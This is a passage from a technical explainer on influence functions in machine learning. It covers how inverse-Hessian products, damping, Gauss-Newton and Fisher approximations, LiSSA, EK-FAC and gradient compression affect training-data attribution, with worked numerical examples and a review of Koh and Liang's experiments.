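The curvature is 1.9 in the direction where both parameters rise together and 0.1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Let the query image be $(1,0.2)$ and a training image with the same label be $(0.2,1)$. Their dot product is 0.4, the sum of $0.72$ from the first direction and $-0.32$ from the second. Dividing each part by its curvature gives $0.38$ and $-3.2$, which sum to $-2.8$. The images have the same overall brightness, but they differ in which pixel is brighter. The model has learned plenty about overall brightness from other examples but little about which pixel is brighter, and in that second direction, training on this image makes the model worse on the query.

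The training-loss factor limits the inverse Hessian's effect. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) show in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* that, for squared error and logistic loss, an example's influence on a prediction is the product of the prediction's sensitivity to the example's target value and the example's residual, the gap between its target and the model's output. To first order, deleting an example is equivalent to changing its target to the model's current prediction, so deleting an example that the model fits perfectly changes nothing, however flat the loss is around the trained parameters.

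Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, investigated what gradient similarity misses. They took ten factual sentences, such as one about the *Mona Lisa*, and a paraphrase of each. For every pair among the 20 sentences, they computed the similarity of the gradients in the language model OPT-1.3B, with and without the inverse of a damped substitute for the Hessian. Including the inverse generally made unrelated sentences look less alike, so the paraphrases stood out more clearly.

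They suggest that high-curvature directions carry what most text has in common, such as sentence structure, while flatter directions carry more specific content. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian suppresses the common part, whereas principal component analysis, a standard method for simplifying data, keeps the directions of greatest variation. The multiplication is more like TF-IDF, a weighting scheme from text search in which a word counts for less the more documents contain it. Klochkov and Liu show that influence reduces to a form of TF-IDF for a very simple language model that ignores word order. The explanation remains a conjecture for OPT. Ten pairs are a small sample, and a high similarity between paraphrases does not establish that training on one would lower the loss on the other.

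### Damping in a two-direction example

The flat directions that make the inverse Hessian informative also make it unstable. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H+\lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is a positive constant and $I$ is the identity matrix. Damping adds $\lambda$ to every curvature $\kappa_j$ and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

Consider a model with two parameters and curvatures of 10 and 0.1. Training example A has gradient $(1,0)$, B has $(0,1)$, and the query has $(1,1)$. The score is minus the influence, so a positive score means that extra weight on the example lowers the query's loss.

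| Matrix between the gradients | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Identity (gradient similarity) | 1 | 1 |
| Inverse Hessian, no damping | 0.1 | 10 |
| Inverse Hessian, damping 0.1 | 0.099 | 5 |
| Inverse Hessian, damping 1 | 0.091 | 0.91 |

Gradient similarity gives A and B the same score, but the inverse Hessian makes B a hundred times as influential as A. Damping of 0.1 halves B's score but hardly changes A's, because the curvature in A's direction is much greater than 0.1. With damping of 1, B is only ten times as influential as A.

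To describe this effect, Klochkov and Liu multiply the damped inverse by $\lambda$, which does not change the ranking. Each direction then has weight $\lambda/(\kappa_j+\lambda)$, which is close to 1 where the curvature is far below $\lambda$ and close to 0 where it is far above. The damped inverse therefore gives very flat directions nearly equal weight but still suppresses steep ones. If $\lambda$ is far above every curvature, all the weights approach 1 and the ranking matches that of gradient similarity. In the example, a damping of 100 gives weights of 0.91 and 1.00.

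If the second curvature is $-0.1$ instead of 0.1, as may happen when training stops at a point that is not a minimum, the score of B becomes $-10$. B then changes from helpful to harmful, and the formula implies that extra weight on B would raise the loss on B itself. This happens because a Newton step moves to the point where the quadratic approximation has zero slope, and along a direction of negative curvature that point is a maximum.

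A little damping can make the score more extreme. With $\lambda=0.11$, a curvature of $-0.1$ becomes 0.01, and the score jumps to 100. At exactly $\lambda=0.1$, the matrix has no inverse. Only a larger constant gives moderate scores, such as 1.1 at $\lambda=1$. The damping must therefore be well above the size of the most negative curvature, which may be enough to blur many of the informative flat directions. Damping also changes what the score estimates, because it penalises any movement away from the trained parameters.

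Another remedy is to discard the flat directions. *TLXML* (2025), which applies influence functions to models that learn how to learn new tasks, uses the pseudo-inverse, a matrix that inverts the Hessian along curved directions and returns zero along flat ones. The justification is that the risk is constant along a flat direction, so the final position along it depends on the starting point and the training algorithm. The two remedies can give very different scores. If the curvature for B were exactly zero, the pseudo-inverse would give it a score of 0, while damping of 0.1 would give it a score of 10. When a direction is only nearly flat, someone has to choose a cut-off for treating it as flat, and that choice can move an example like B from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

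### The Gauss-Newton matrix

Negative curvature has a specific source, and the Gauss-Newton matrix removes it. A neural network first computes outputs from its parameters, and the loss then compares those outputs with the target. Applying the chain rule twice splits the Hessian into two parts:

$$H=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i}J_i^{\top}B_iJ_i}_{G}+\frac1n\sum_{i}\sum_{m}r_{im}\,\nabla^2h_m(x_i,\theta).$$

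Here $h_m$ is the network's $m$-th output and $J_i$ contains the first derivatives of all its outputs on example $i$. The matrix $B_i$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and $r_{im}$ is the first derivative of the loss with respect to output $m$. For half the squared error, $r_{im}$ is the prediction minus the target.

The first part, $G$, is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It includes only the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, as if those outputs were linear in the parameters. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification) are, then $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. It can still have zero eigenvalues, so both Bae and colleagues and Grosse and colleagues use $G+\lambda I$, which is invertible for any positive $\lambda$. In the two-direction example with a damping of 0.11,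 B's score would be at most 9.1, instead of 100, if the curvature were zero or more.

The Gauss-Newton matrix omits the part of the Hessian that contains the curvature of the outputs, weighted by the residuals. Suppose a model predicts $\theta^2$, the current parameter is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. If the target is 1, the residual is zero, so the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix both equal 4. If the target is 4, the omitted part is $(1-4)\times2=-6$, so the Hessian is $-2$ while the Gauss-Newton matrix is still 4.

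$G$ equals the Hessian when the outputs are linear in the parameters, as in linear and logistic regression, or when the residuals are all zero. For other cases, *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the difference by an expression that shrinks with the residuals. The paper also notes that the definition of $G$ depends on which computations we assign to the network and which to the loss. If we count the whole network as part of the loss, no term is discarded and $G$ equals the Hessian.

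### Two matrices named after Fisher

Many papers speak of the Fisher information matrix instead. It applies to models that predict a probability for each possible label $y$. For each training input, one draws a label from the model's own predictions, computes the gradient of its log-probability, and multiplies that gradient by its own transpose. The Fisher matrix is the average result:

$$F=\frac1n\sum_{i}\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid x_i)}\left[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x_i)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x_i)^{\top}\right].$$

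The Fisher matrix $F$ measures how quickly the model's predicted probabilities change as the parameters move. For cross-entropy with the usual softmax outputs, and for squared error read as Gaussian noise of fixed variance, $F$ equals the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, so both discard the same part of the Hessian. They are equal because the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs does not depend on the label in those cases, so averaging over labels drawn from the model makes no difference. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) treats the two names as interchangeable for this reason.

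The empirical Fisher matrix looks almost identical, but it uses the actual training labels:

$$\tilde F=\frac1n\sum_i\nabla L(z_i,\theta)\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta)^{\top}.$$

Despite its name, the empirical Fisher $\tilde F$ is not an estimate of $F$ from a sample, since its labels do not come from the model. With half the squared error and a single output, each term of $F$ is the output's gradient times its transpose, and $\tilde F$ multiplies that term by the squared residual, so it shrinks as the fit improves even if the curvature stays the same. In the three-point regression of the previous section, the Hessian and the Fisher matrix are both 4.67, and the empirical Fisher is fairly close at 5.79. If the three points lay ten times closer to the fitted line, the empirical Fisher would fall to 0.058 and the other two would not change.

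Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher approaches the true Fisher near a minimum only if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and there is enough data to recover it. A common defence of the empirical Fisher omits these two conditions. In their logistic regression examples, the approximation could fail badly at the minimum, even with plenty of data, when the model could not represent the true distribution. The classifiers in those cases were at least 85% accurate, compared with 73% where the model's assumptions were correct, so high accuracy did not guarantee a good approximation. Large networks tend to violate the second condition because they can fit their training data almost perfectly, which drives the empirical Fisher towards zero. Saving computation is not a good reason to use the empirical Fisher either, because drawing a single label from the model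 for each input gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation.

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports results for these choices on a vision-language model with about two billion parameters, about 600 million of which were included in the calculation. The exact Hessian had strong negative curvature. Running the iterative solver for 160 steps instead of 10 raised the largest influence from 0.19 to 3.31 and replaced all ten of the most influential examples. The Gauss-Newton matrix had no negative curvature, but the solver did not converge reliably even with heavy damping.

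The empirical Fisher added hardly any curvature information. It was built from only 32 gradients, which were nearly perpendicular to one another and covered a minute share of the 600 million dimensions. Everywhere else the damped matrix was just $\lambda I$. Multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse therefore barely changed its direction (the cosine between the two was 0.987), so the method was close to gradient similarity. The solver's error was tiny, and rankings based on separate sets of examples had a correlation of 0.993, but the rankings were this stable because they depended so little on curvature. This matters if curvature improves the estimates, as *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong and Mlodozeniec, 2025) found in a controlled classification setting, where more accurate approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores.

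## Computing the inverse-Hessian product in large models

The direct way to evaluate the influence formula is to build the Hessian and invert it. According to Koh and Liang, this takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations for $n$ examples and $p$ parameters. The $np^2$ term comes from adding up the examples' second derivatives, and the $p^3$ term comes from the inversion. For a simple digit classifier with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 images, the total is about four trillion operations, which an ordinary computer can handle. With a million parameters, the inversion alone takes about $10^{18}$ operations, and the matrix takes up four terabytes in single precision.

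We only need the product of the inverse Hessian with a gradient, not the inverse itself. The inverse Hessian sits between the query's gradient and the training example's gradient, so we can multiply it by either one first. If we start with the query, we solve a large system of equations once, for $s=H^{-1}\nabla f$, instead of $n$ times, once for each training example. The influence of each training example is then a dot product, $-s^{\top}\nabla L(z_i)$. Grosse and colleagues count this order of calculation among the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining.

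### Conjugate gradients and the stochastic series

To find $s$ without forming $H$, we need a way to multiply $H$ by a vector $v$. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. In the restaurant's model with a rain supplement, raising the supplement by one minute changes both components of the gradient by 0.04, and these two numbers are the Hessian's second column. For a neural network, automatic differentiation computes $Hv$ exactly, for any $v$, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. Pearlmutter published the method in 1994, according to *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026).

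The conjugate gradient algorithm, from 1952, computes $H^{-1}v$ by minimisation. If $H$ is positive definite, the function $\tfrac12t^{\top}Ht-v^{\top}t$ is lowest at $t=H^{-1}v$, where its gradient $Ht-v$ is zero. The algorithm starts at $t=0$ and moves in the direction $v$ until the function stops falling. Each later direction is the current residual $v-Ht$ plus a multiple of the previous direction, chosen so that the new move does not undo earlier progress. Each step takes one Hessian-vector product.

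In the earlier example, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and a query gradient of $(1,1)$, the answer is $(0.1,10)$. The algorithm's first step reaches $(0.198,0.198)$ and its second reaches the answer exactly. With $p$ parameters, it needs at most $p$ steps in exact arithmetic, and far fewer often give a good approximation.

Each conjugate gradient step needs a product with the full Hessian, which requires a pass through all $n$ training examples. Estimating the product from a small random batch works poorly, because the rule for combining directions assumes that the matrix stays the same from step to step. Negative curvature is a more basic problem, because the quadratic function that the method minimises then has no lowest point.

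Koh and Liang therefore preferred a stochastic series, adapted from an optimisation algorithm called LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm). For a number $a$ between 0 and 1, the inverse $1/a$ equals $1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\cdots$, and the same holds for a matrix whose curvatures all lie in that range. To apply the series to a vector, set $r_0=v$ and repeat

$$r_j=v+(I-H)\,r_{j-1}.$$

LiSSA replaces $H$ at each step with the Hessian of one randomly drawn example. These Hessians average to $H$ and the draws are independent, so the expected result is the same as if every step used $H$. Individual results are noisy, so practitioners usually run the recursion several times and average the results.

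Koh and Liang used 5,000 steps and 10 repeats on the 55,000 images of digits, for a total of 50,000 single-example products. A single step of conjugate gradients would have required 55,000 products. One repeat was noisier but still identified the most influential examples.

Deep networks are less forgiving. Their curvatures can be far above 1, so the matrix needs a scaling factor $\alpha$. With damping $\lambda$ and the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ in place of the Hessian, the recursion becomes

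$$r_j=v+\left(I-\alpha(G+\lambda I)\right)r_{j-1},$$

and $\alpha r_j$ approaches the damped inverse product. The standard guarantee of convergence requires $\alpha(G+\lambda I)$ to have no curvature above 1, and when random batches stand in for the full data, every batch must meet the condition. A factor that is too large makes the terms grow without limit, while one that is too small makes progress very slow. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, tried powers of ten from 1 down to 0.00001. The best value was 1 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 0.1 for one trained on images of clothing and 0.01 for one trained on small photographs, and the quality of the influence estimates was very sensitive to the choice.

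### Stopping the series early

The series converges at a different speed in each direction. If the curvature along a direction is 0.01, the exact inverse is 100. The first 101 terms, $1+0.99+0.99^2+\cdots$, sum to 63.8, which is about what the inverse would be with damping of 0.0057, $1/(0.01+0.0057)$. The table repeats the calculation for a steeper and a flatter direction.

| Curvature | Exact inverse | Sum of 101 terms | Equivalent damping |
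|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.000002 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 63.8 | 0.0057 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 96.1 | 0.0094 |

Ordinary damping adds the same constant to every curvature, whereas stopping early hardly affects the steep directions. The flattest direction in the table should count ten times as much as the one above it, but it counts only 1.5 times as much. It would take about 4,600 terms to get within 1% of the exact value for that direction, so LiSSA can need thousands of steps. Wang and colleagues approximate the damping implied by stopping after $J$ terms as $1/(\alpha J)$. This gives 0.0099 here, which is correct in the limit of zero curvature but too high for a curvature of 0.01.

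If the curvature is $-0.01$, the terms grow instead of shrinking. The first 101 terms sum to 173, but the exact inverse is $-100$, so the sum has the wrong sign.

Wang and colleagues tested whether it matters if the flat directions have not converged, using the digit and clothing networks with very light damping. They judged the estimates by the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the outputs that a method predicts for models trained on random subsets of the data and the outputs of models actually retrained on those subsets. The score fell markedly when they kept only the directions with high curvature. As the series ran, the score also kept rising after the steep directions had converged, because the flatter ones were still converging. An engineer who stops LiSSA when the answer seems to have settled may therefore lose much of the useful information.

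### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Iterative solvers have to start again for each query. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) instead approximates the Hessian with a matrix that is easy to invert, so the inversion happens once per model. K-FAC was originally an optimisation method for speeding up training.

A network layer with $M$ inputs $a$ and weights $W$ computes $P$ outputs $s=Wa$. If the loss depends on $W$ only through $s$, its gradient with respect to $W$ is $d\,a^{\top}$, where $d$ is its gradient with respect to $s$, so each weight's gradient is the product of one input and one output gradient. For the usual language-model loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher matrix, so each entry is the average product of two weights' gradients, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions.

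K-FAC makes two approximations to these averages. It first sets every entry that links weights in different layers to zero, so that each layer has its own block and we can invert the blocks separately. Within a block, it then assumes that the inputs are independent of the output gradients. The average of a product is then the product of the averages:

$$G_{\text{layer}}=\mathbb E\left[aa^{\top}\otimes dd^{\top}\right]\approx \mathbb E\left[aa^{\top}\right]\otimes\mathbb E\left[dd^{\top}\right]=A\otimes S.$$

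The Kronecker product $A\otimes S$ is a large matrix containing every product of an entry of $A$ with an entry of $S$. Its inverse is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$, so we never need to write out the large matrix. If we write this layer's part of the query's gradient as a $P\times M$ matrix $V$, the inverse product is $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block has a trillion entries. The factors $A$ and $S$ have a million entries each. Inverting them takes on the order of $M^3+P^3$ operations, or two billion, instead of the $10^{18}$ needed to invert the full block.

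The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and half the examples have an input $a$ of 2 and an output gradient $d$ of 2, while the other half have zero for both. The true curvature is the average of $a^2d^2$, which is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $d^2$ and gets $2\times2=4$. If half the examples instead have $a=2$ and $d=0$, and the other half have $a=0$ and $d=2$, the true curvature is 0, but K-FAC still gives 4.

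EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, fixes errors of this kind. It keeps the eigenvectors of $A\otimes S$ but measures the curvature along each one by averaging the squared projections of the gradients onto it. In the one-weight layer this gives the correct 8 and 0. A layer has only as many eigenvalues as weights, so storing them is feasible, and damping adds $\lambda$ to each. The correction requires another pass over the data. It changes only the curvature assigned to each direction, so it cannot fix inaccurate eigenvectors.

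Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, restricting the calculation to the multilayer-perceptron layers. They found that it was about as accurate as LiSSA and computed the inverse product orders of magnitude faster. EK-FAC is less suited to convolutional networks, where it also relies on the assumptions that derivatives at different positions in an image are uncorrelated and have the same statistics.

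### Using EK-FAC to speed up the series

EK-FAC is fast but has a fixed error, whereas the series can be made as accurate as we like by running enough steps. ASTRA, an algorithm by Wang and colleagues, combines them by multiplying each step of the series by the EK-FAC inverse. Suppose the true curvatures are 10 and 0.1, and EK-FAC estimates them as 8 and 0.12. Dividing by the estimates gives curvatures of 1.25 and 0.83. With $\alpha=1$, the error in each direction then shrinks to a quarter or less at every step, so five steps bring it below 0.1%. Without EK-FAC, and with $\alpha=0.1$ so that the steep direction converges, the error in the flat direction takes about 460 steps to fall below 1%.

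The experiments used noisy batches, and ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. The same scaling factor of 0.01 worked in all four settings where Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with the plain series. They tested the resulting influence estimates on small regression problems, image classifiers and a fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model. ASTRA scored higher than EK-FAC in almost every setting, often reaching a linear datamodeling score of about 0.5, or 0.6 after averaging over several trained models. For the convolutional network, the averaged score was 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC.

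This is strong evidence that errors in the inverse product limit the accuracy of influence estimates, since both methods used the same damping. The extra computation is a few hundred Hessian-vector products per query, which is small compared with searching a large training set, since the search requires the gradient of every example.

### Storing the training gradients

Even if the inverse-Hessian product could be computed instantly, the search through training gradients would remain. Handling many queries together reduces the computation this search needs per query. Grosse and colleagues compute each training gradient once and compare it with dozens of queries before discarding it. They compress the queries' gradients so that more fit in memory. However, a query that arrives later requires another pass over the training data.

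The alternative is to store the training gradients. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) point out in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that one gradient takes 16 GB in half precision for a model with 8 billion parameters. Gradients for a million examples would need 16 petabytes, so storing them for reuse requires compression.

TRAK (Park et al., 2023) compresses each gradient to $D$ numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. The curvature matrix shrinks to $D\times D$, so we can invert it directly. Random projection preserves dot products only approximately. For two perpendicular gradients of length one, the projected dot product is typically off by about $1/\sqrt D$, or 0.03 if $D$ is 1,024. An error of that size can easily hide weak relationships between examples.

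The random matrix can itself be enormous. Later methods, including LoGRA and TrackStar, avoid this by compressing the rows and columns of each layer's gradient matrix separately. For a GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, reducing each side to a quarter leaves 147,456 entries. Projecting the flattened gradient to that size would require a random matrix with about 350 billion entries, while the two matrices that compress the rows and columns have 2.5 million in total.

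*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduces TrackStar, a method for searching whole pretraining data sets. It rescales each gradient using statistics that the training algorithm has already collected, projects it, corrects it for curvature and scales it to length one. The last step stops a few examples with very large gradients from dominating every ranking, but the scores no longer estimate how large a change removing an example would cause.

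TrackStar's curvature matrix is an adjusted empirical Fisher matrix. The documentation of Bergson, an open-source library that includes the method, describes fitting one matrix to the training gradients and another to the query gradients, then mixing them to give less weight to a chosen number of gradient components. The mixed matrix therefore depends on the queries as well as on the model and its training data.

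With projected gradients, increasing $D$ improves accuracy but also increases storage and query time. Storing $n$ gradients takes $nD$ numbers, and reading them back takes most of the time needed to answer a query. The curvature matrix takes another $D^2$ numbers, which is more than 80 GB for the GPT-2 layer above. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to reduce each of these two burdens.

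To save storage, the method approximates each projected gradient, a 192 by 768 matrix in this example, by the product of one column and one row. This reduces the numbers stored from 147,456 to 960. Li and colleagues found that for a fixed amount of storage, enlarging the projection worked better than keeping more columns and rows.

LoRIF approximates the curvature using only the $r$ directions in which the training gradients are largest. An algebraic identity then gives the damped inverse without forming the $D\times D$ matrix. These $r$ directions receive their usual weight, $1/(\sigma_j^2+\lambda)$, where $\sigma_j^2$ is the total squared size of the gradients along direction $j$. All other directions receive $1/\lambda$, as if they were completely flat, so none are discarded and the steepest directions still count for less. With $r$ much smaller than $D$, the accuracy approached that of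 the full matrix.

In one test with 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, LoGRA took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading gradients. Storing one column and one row per gradient cut this to 11 seconds, and a more efficient curvature calculation cut another four, so almost all of the speedup came from storage. The curvature improvement matters mainly because it allows a larger $D$. Li and colleagues applied LoRIF to a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million training examples.

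Heo and colleagues go further and store only the sign of each coordinate, plus one scale per layer. They first rescale the gradients by the inverse square root of the damped curvature, so that influence becomes a dot product, and then choose the directions in which the rescaled training gradients are largest. They prove that among linear compressions of a given size, this choice minimises the worst error over all queries of bounded size, averaged over the training examples. In practice, they use EK-FAC to approximate these directions. On GPT-2, their method achieved a higher linear datamodeling score with 96 KB per example than any competing compression method, including LoRIF, did with 1,536 KB.

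For a 32-billion-parameter model, each compressed gradient took up about 116 KB instead of 62 GB. Computing and storing the compressed gradients took a quarter of a second per example on one GPU, or nearly three days for a million examples. Retraining was impractical at this size, so Heo and colleagues measured how well the compressed rankings agreed with those from uncompressed EK-FAC. On GPT-2, versions that agreed better with EK-FAC also tended to predict the results of retraining better, but the test on the larger model would not detect errors in EK-FAC itself.

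The methods therefore divide the work differently:

| Method | Curvature | Training gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | New solve per query, with all $n$ examples at each step | Compute again, or store in full |
| LiSSA | New solve per query, often thousands of steps | Compute again, or store in full |
| EK-FAC | Fit once, with two small matrices per layer and one eigenvalue per weight | Compute again, or store in full |
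| TRAK, TrackStar | Fit once in the projected space, $D^2$ numbers | Store $D$ numbers per example |
| LoRIF | Fit once, $Dr$ numbers | Store one or a few rows and columns per layer |

### Which approximation loses the most accuracy

K-FAC approximates the true Hessian in four steps. It replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, treats each layer separately, uses Kronecker eigenvectors, and takes its eigenvalues from the two Kronecker factors. Hong and Mlodozeniec measured the error from each step on networks small enough to compute the true Hessian. They used 1,617 training images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and varied the length of training and the networks' depth and width. For each setting, they retrained about 5,000 times, using 100 random halves of the data with 50 random seeds each. They also checked each approximate inverse by multiplying its output by the true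 Hessian and comparing the result with the original vector.

More accurate matrices tended to give better influence scores. The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix gave the best scores, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix with separate layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The gaps narrowed as training approached convergence. For networks with eight layers, the table gives each step's share of the total error in the inverse, followed by its share of the total loss in linear datamodeling score. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

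| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% / 71.6% | 2.6% / 19.4% | 0.04% / 5.2% |
| Separating the layers | 6.7% / 13.1% | 12.6% / 26.3% | 8.3% / 47.0% |
| Kronecker eigenvectors (EK-FAC) | 29.6% / −2.3% | 26.8% / 30.4% | 50.7% / 8.7% |
| Uncorrected eigenvalues (K-FAC) | 60.2% / 17.6% | 58.1% / 24.0% | 41.0% / 39.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, the uncorrected eigenvalues cause most of the error and most of the loss in influence quality. The claim about error is broadly right, since leaving the eigenvalues uncorrected contributed the most to the matrix error in six of the eight distinct settings. But it caused the largest loss of score in only two. After 10 epochs, the switch to the Gauss-Newton matrix added little error but caused most of the loss of score, and after 1,000 epochs separating the layers caused the largest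 loss. Matrix errors reduce influence quality more in some directions than in others, so a single measure of matrix error is a poor guide to which approximation to improve first.

These networks were tiny, and none was a transformer. Hong and Mlodozeniec also used no damping and discarded every direction with curvature below 0.0001 in magnitude, without testing other cut-offs. A different cut-off might change the shares, given how much the flat directions contributed in the experiments with ASTRA.

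### Whether the curvature correction pays

The evidence for language models is less clear. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used their library to compare four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They averaged the linear datamodeling score over 50 queries, with 400 retrained models as the reference. EK-FAC scored 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184. However, TrackStar used gradients compressed to 1,024 numbers per module, while EK-FAC used full gradients, so we can't tell from this comparison which has the better curvature matrix.

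Two methods that follow the training run instead of relying on the final model did better. SOURCE, which approximates the run in a few segments, scored 0.387, and MAGIC, which differentiates through every step, scored 0.983. Much of EK-FAC's shortfall may therefore come from using only the final model, which improving the inverse would not fix. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to full differentiation that the available resources allow, and recommend TrackStar when the training set is very large or there are many queries.

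Sindlinger and colleagues used the same library but compressed the gradients for every method. They measured how often the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the grammatical pattern or fact behind a query. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity, which has no curvature correction, was consistently the weakest. Even a crude correction therefore seems worthwhile, at least for finding relevant text. These results don't show whether removing the top-ranked sentences would change the model most.

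Other results are less favourable. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of fine-tuned models in which gradient similarity often matched EK-FAC, and Wang and colleagues mention public comparisons in which influence functions computed with LiSSA did worse than plain dot products. Wang and colleagues' own results suggest that the poor LiSSA scores may reflect the solver more than the value of curvature, because a badly tuned or unfinished solve can distort the ranking.

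Researchers also disagree about whether the eigenvalue correction helps. Hong and Mlodozeniec found that EK-FAC generally beat K-FAC, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear gain and used K-FAC to save a pass over the data. The experiments differ in model size, gradient compression and measure of success, any of which could explain the different results. Compression is a plausible cause, because random projection mixes the directions whose curvatures EK-FAC is meant to correct. Testing this would require running both methods on the same language model, with and without compression, and scoring them against retraining.

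## What Koh and Liang tested and found

Even with an accurate inverse-Hessian product, the influence formula may fail to predict the effect of retraining. Koh and Liang tested its predictions on three models: a logistic regression that satisfies the assumptions of the derivation, a neural network that had not finished training, and a classifier whose loss has a kink. For each model, they picked a misclassified test image, predicted how its loss would change without a given training example, and then removed that example and retrained to check the prediction.

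### Three comparisons with retraining

The logistic regression model was the ten-digit MNIST classifier mentioned earlier, with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. A penalty on large parameters made the risk strongly convex, so retraining had only one possible solution. Koh and Liang took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in the test loss matched closely, whether they computed the inverse product with conjugate gradients or with the stochastic series. Conditions were close to ideal for the method, since removing one image takes away only 1/55,000 of the training weight.

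The convolutional neural network was a much harder case. It had seven sets of layers, and because it had to be retrained many times, Koh and Liang limited it to 2,616 parameters and a tenth of the MNIST training images. It had not converged after 500,000 steps. Its Hessian had negative curvature in some directions, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 training images with the largest predicted effects, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in the test loss was 0.86.

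That figure is encouraging, but several features of the experiment limit what we can infer from it:

- The network had fewer parameters than training images, whereas modern networks often have far more. Later tests on larger networks gave less consistent results.
- Choosing the 100 images by their predicted effects leaves out any image whose removal matters a great deal but whose predicted effect is small. The experiment could not detect such misses. Images with extreme predictions also spread the data out, which tends to raise a correlation.
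- A correlation ignores scale. Predictions that were all half the true size would still have a correlation of 1.
- Retraining was a warm start. It began from the trained parameters and ran for 30,000 steps, 6% of the original training, so the new model probably stayed near the old one. The result says little about a network trained from scratch without the image.

The third model was a linear support vector machine, which separated 1s from 7s. Its hinge loss is $\max(0,1-s)$, where $s$ is positive if the prediction is correct and grows with the model's confidence. The loss is zero once $s$ reaches 1 and rises in a straight line below that. Straight lines have no curvature, so the only curvature in the Hessian came from the penalty on large parameters. That curvature was 0.01 in every direction, so the inverse Hessian multiplied every gradient by 100. The calculation left out how training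 images at the kink, where a small move in one direction raises the loss, limit changes to the parameters, so it considerably overestimated the effects of removal.

Koh and Liang fixed this by rounding off the kink. They kept the parameters from the original training, but calculated influence with the smooth function

$$t\log\left(1+e^{(1-s)/t}\right),$$

which approaches the hinge loss as $t$ shrinks. With $t=0.001$, its curvature is 250 at the kink and only 0.05 at a distance of 0.01 from it, so the Hessian now registers which images are close to the kink. For the 100 most influential images, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in the original hinge loss. With $t=0.1$ the correlation was still 0.91. The same substitution might work for networks built from ReLUs, units whose output also has a kink, but the convolutional network had smooth units and so did not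 test this.

### The argument for a model that has not converged

The convolutional network did not meet the formula's condition of a zero gradient. Koh and Liang's defence, outlined earlier, splits a Newton step into a part common to all examples and a part specific to one. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the parameters at which training stopped, $g$ the gradient of the risk there, and $C_z$ the curvature of the loss on example $z$ alone. After we add weight $\epsilon$ to $z$, a Newton step from $\tilde\theta$ changes the parameters by

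$$-\left(H+\epsilon C_z\right)^{-1}\left(g+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\tilde\theta)\right)\approx-H^{-1}g-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\tilde\theta).$$

The first term on the right is common to all the retrained models, so only the second, $\epsilon$ times the influence of $z$ on the parameters, affects how examples rank against one another. The experiment fits this reasoning, because a shift shared by all the models doesn't change a correlation.

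The weak point is what the approximation leaves out. Koh and Liang drop the terms in $\epsilon^2$, which is harmless for a small change of weight, but they also drop terms that contain both $\epsilon$ and $g$. The main one is

$$\epsilon H^{-1}C_zH^{-1}g.$$

This term and the influence term are both proportional to $\epsilon$, so shrinking the change of weight does not make this term relatively less important. It also depends on $z$, through $C_z$. It is negligible only if $H^{-1}g$ is small, meaning that the remaining Newton step is short. A small gradient does not guarantee this, because even a small gradient produces a long step in a flat direction. Restoring the missing term amounts to measuring the example's gradient where the Newton step would end instead of where training stopped.

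In the restaurant's one-number model, suppose training stops when the prediction is 35 minutes instead of 30. A delivery that took 32 minutes should have an influence of 2 on the prediction, but at 35 the formula gives $-3$, which has the wrong sign. Because all the deliveries have the same curvature, every other delivery's influence is also too low by 5, and the ranking stays the same, as the argument implies.

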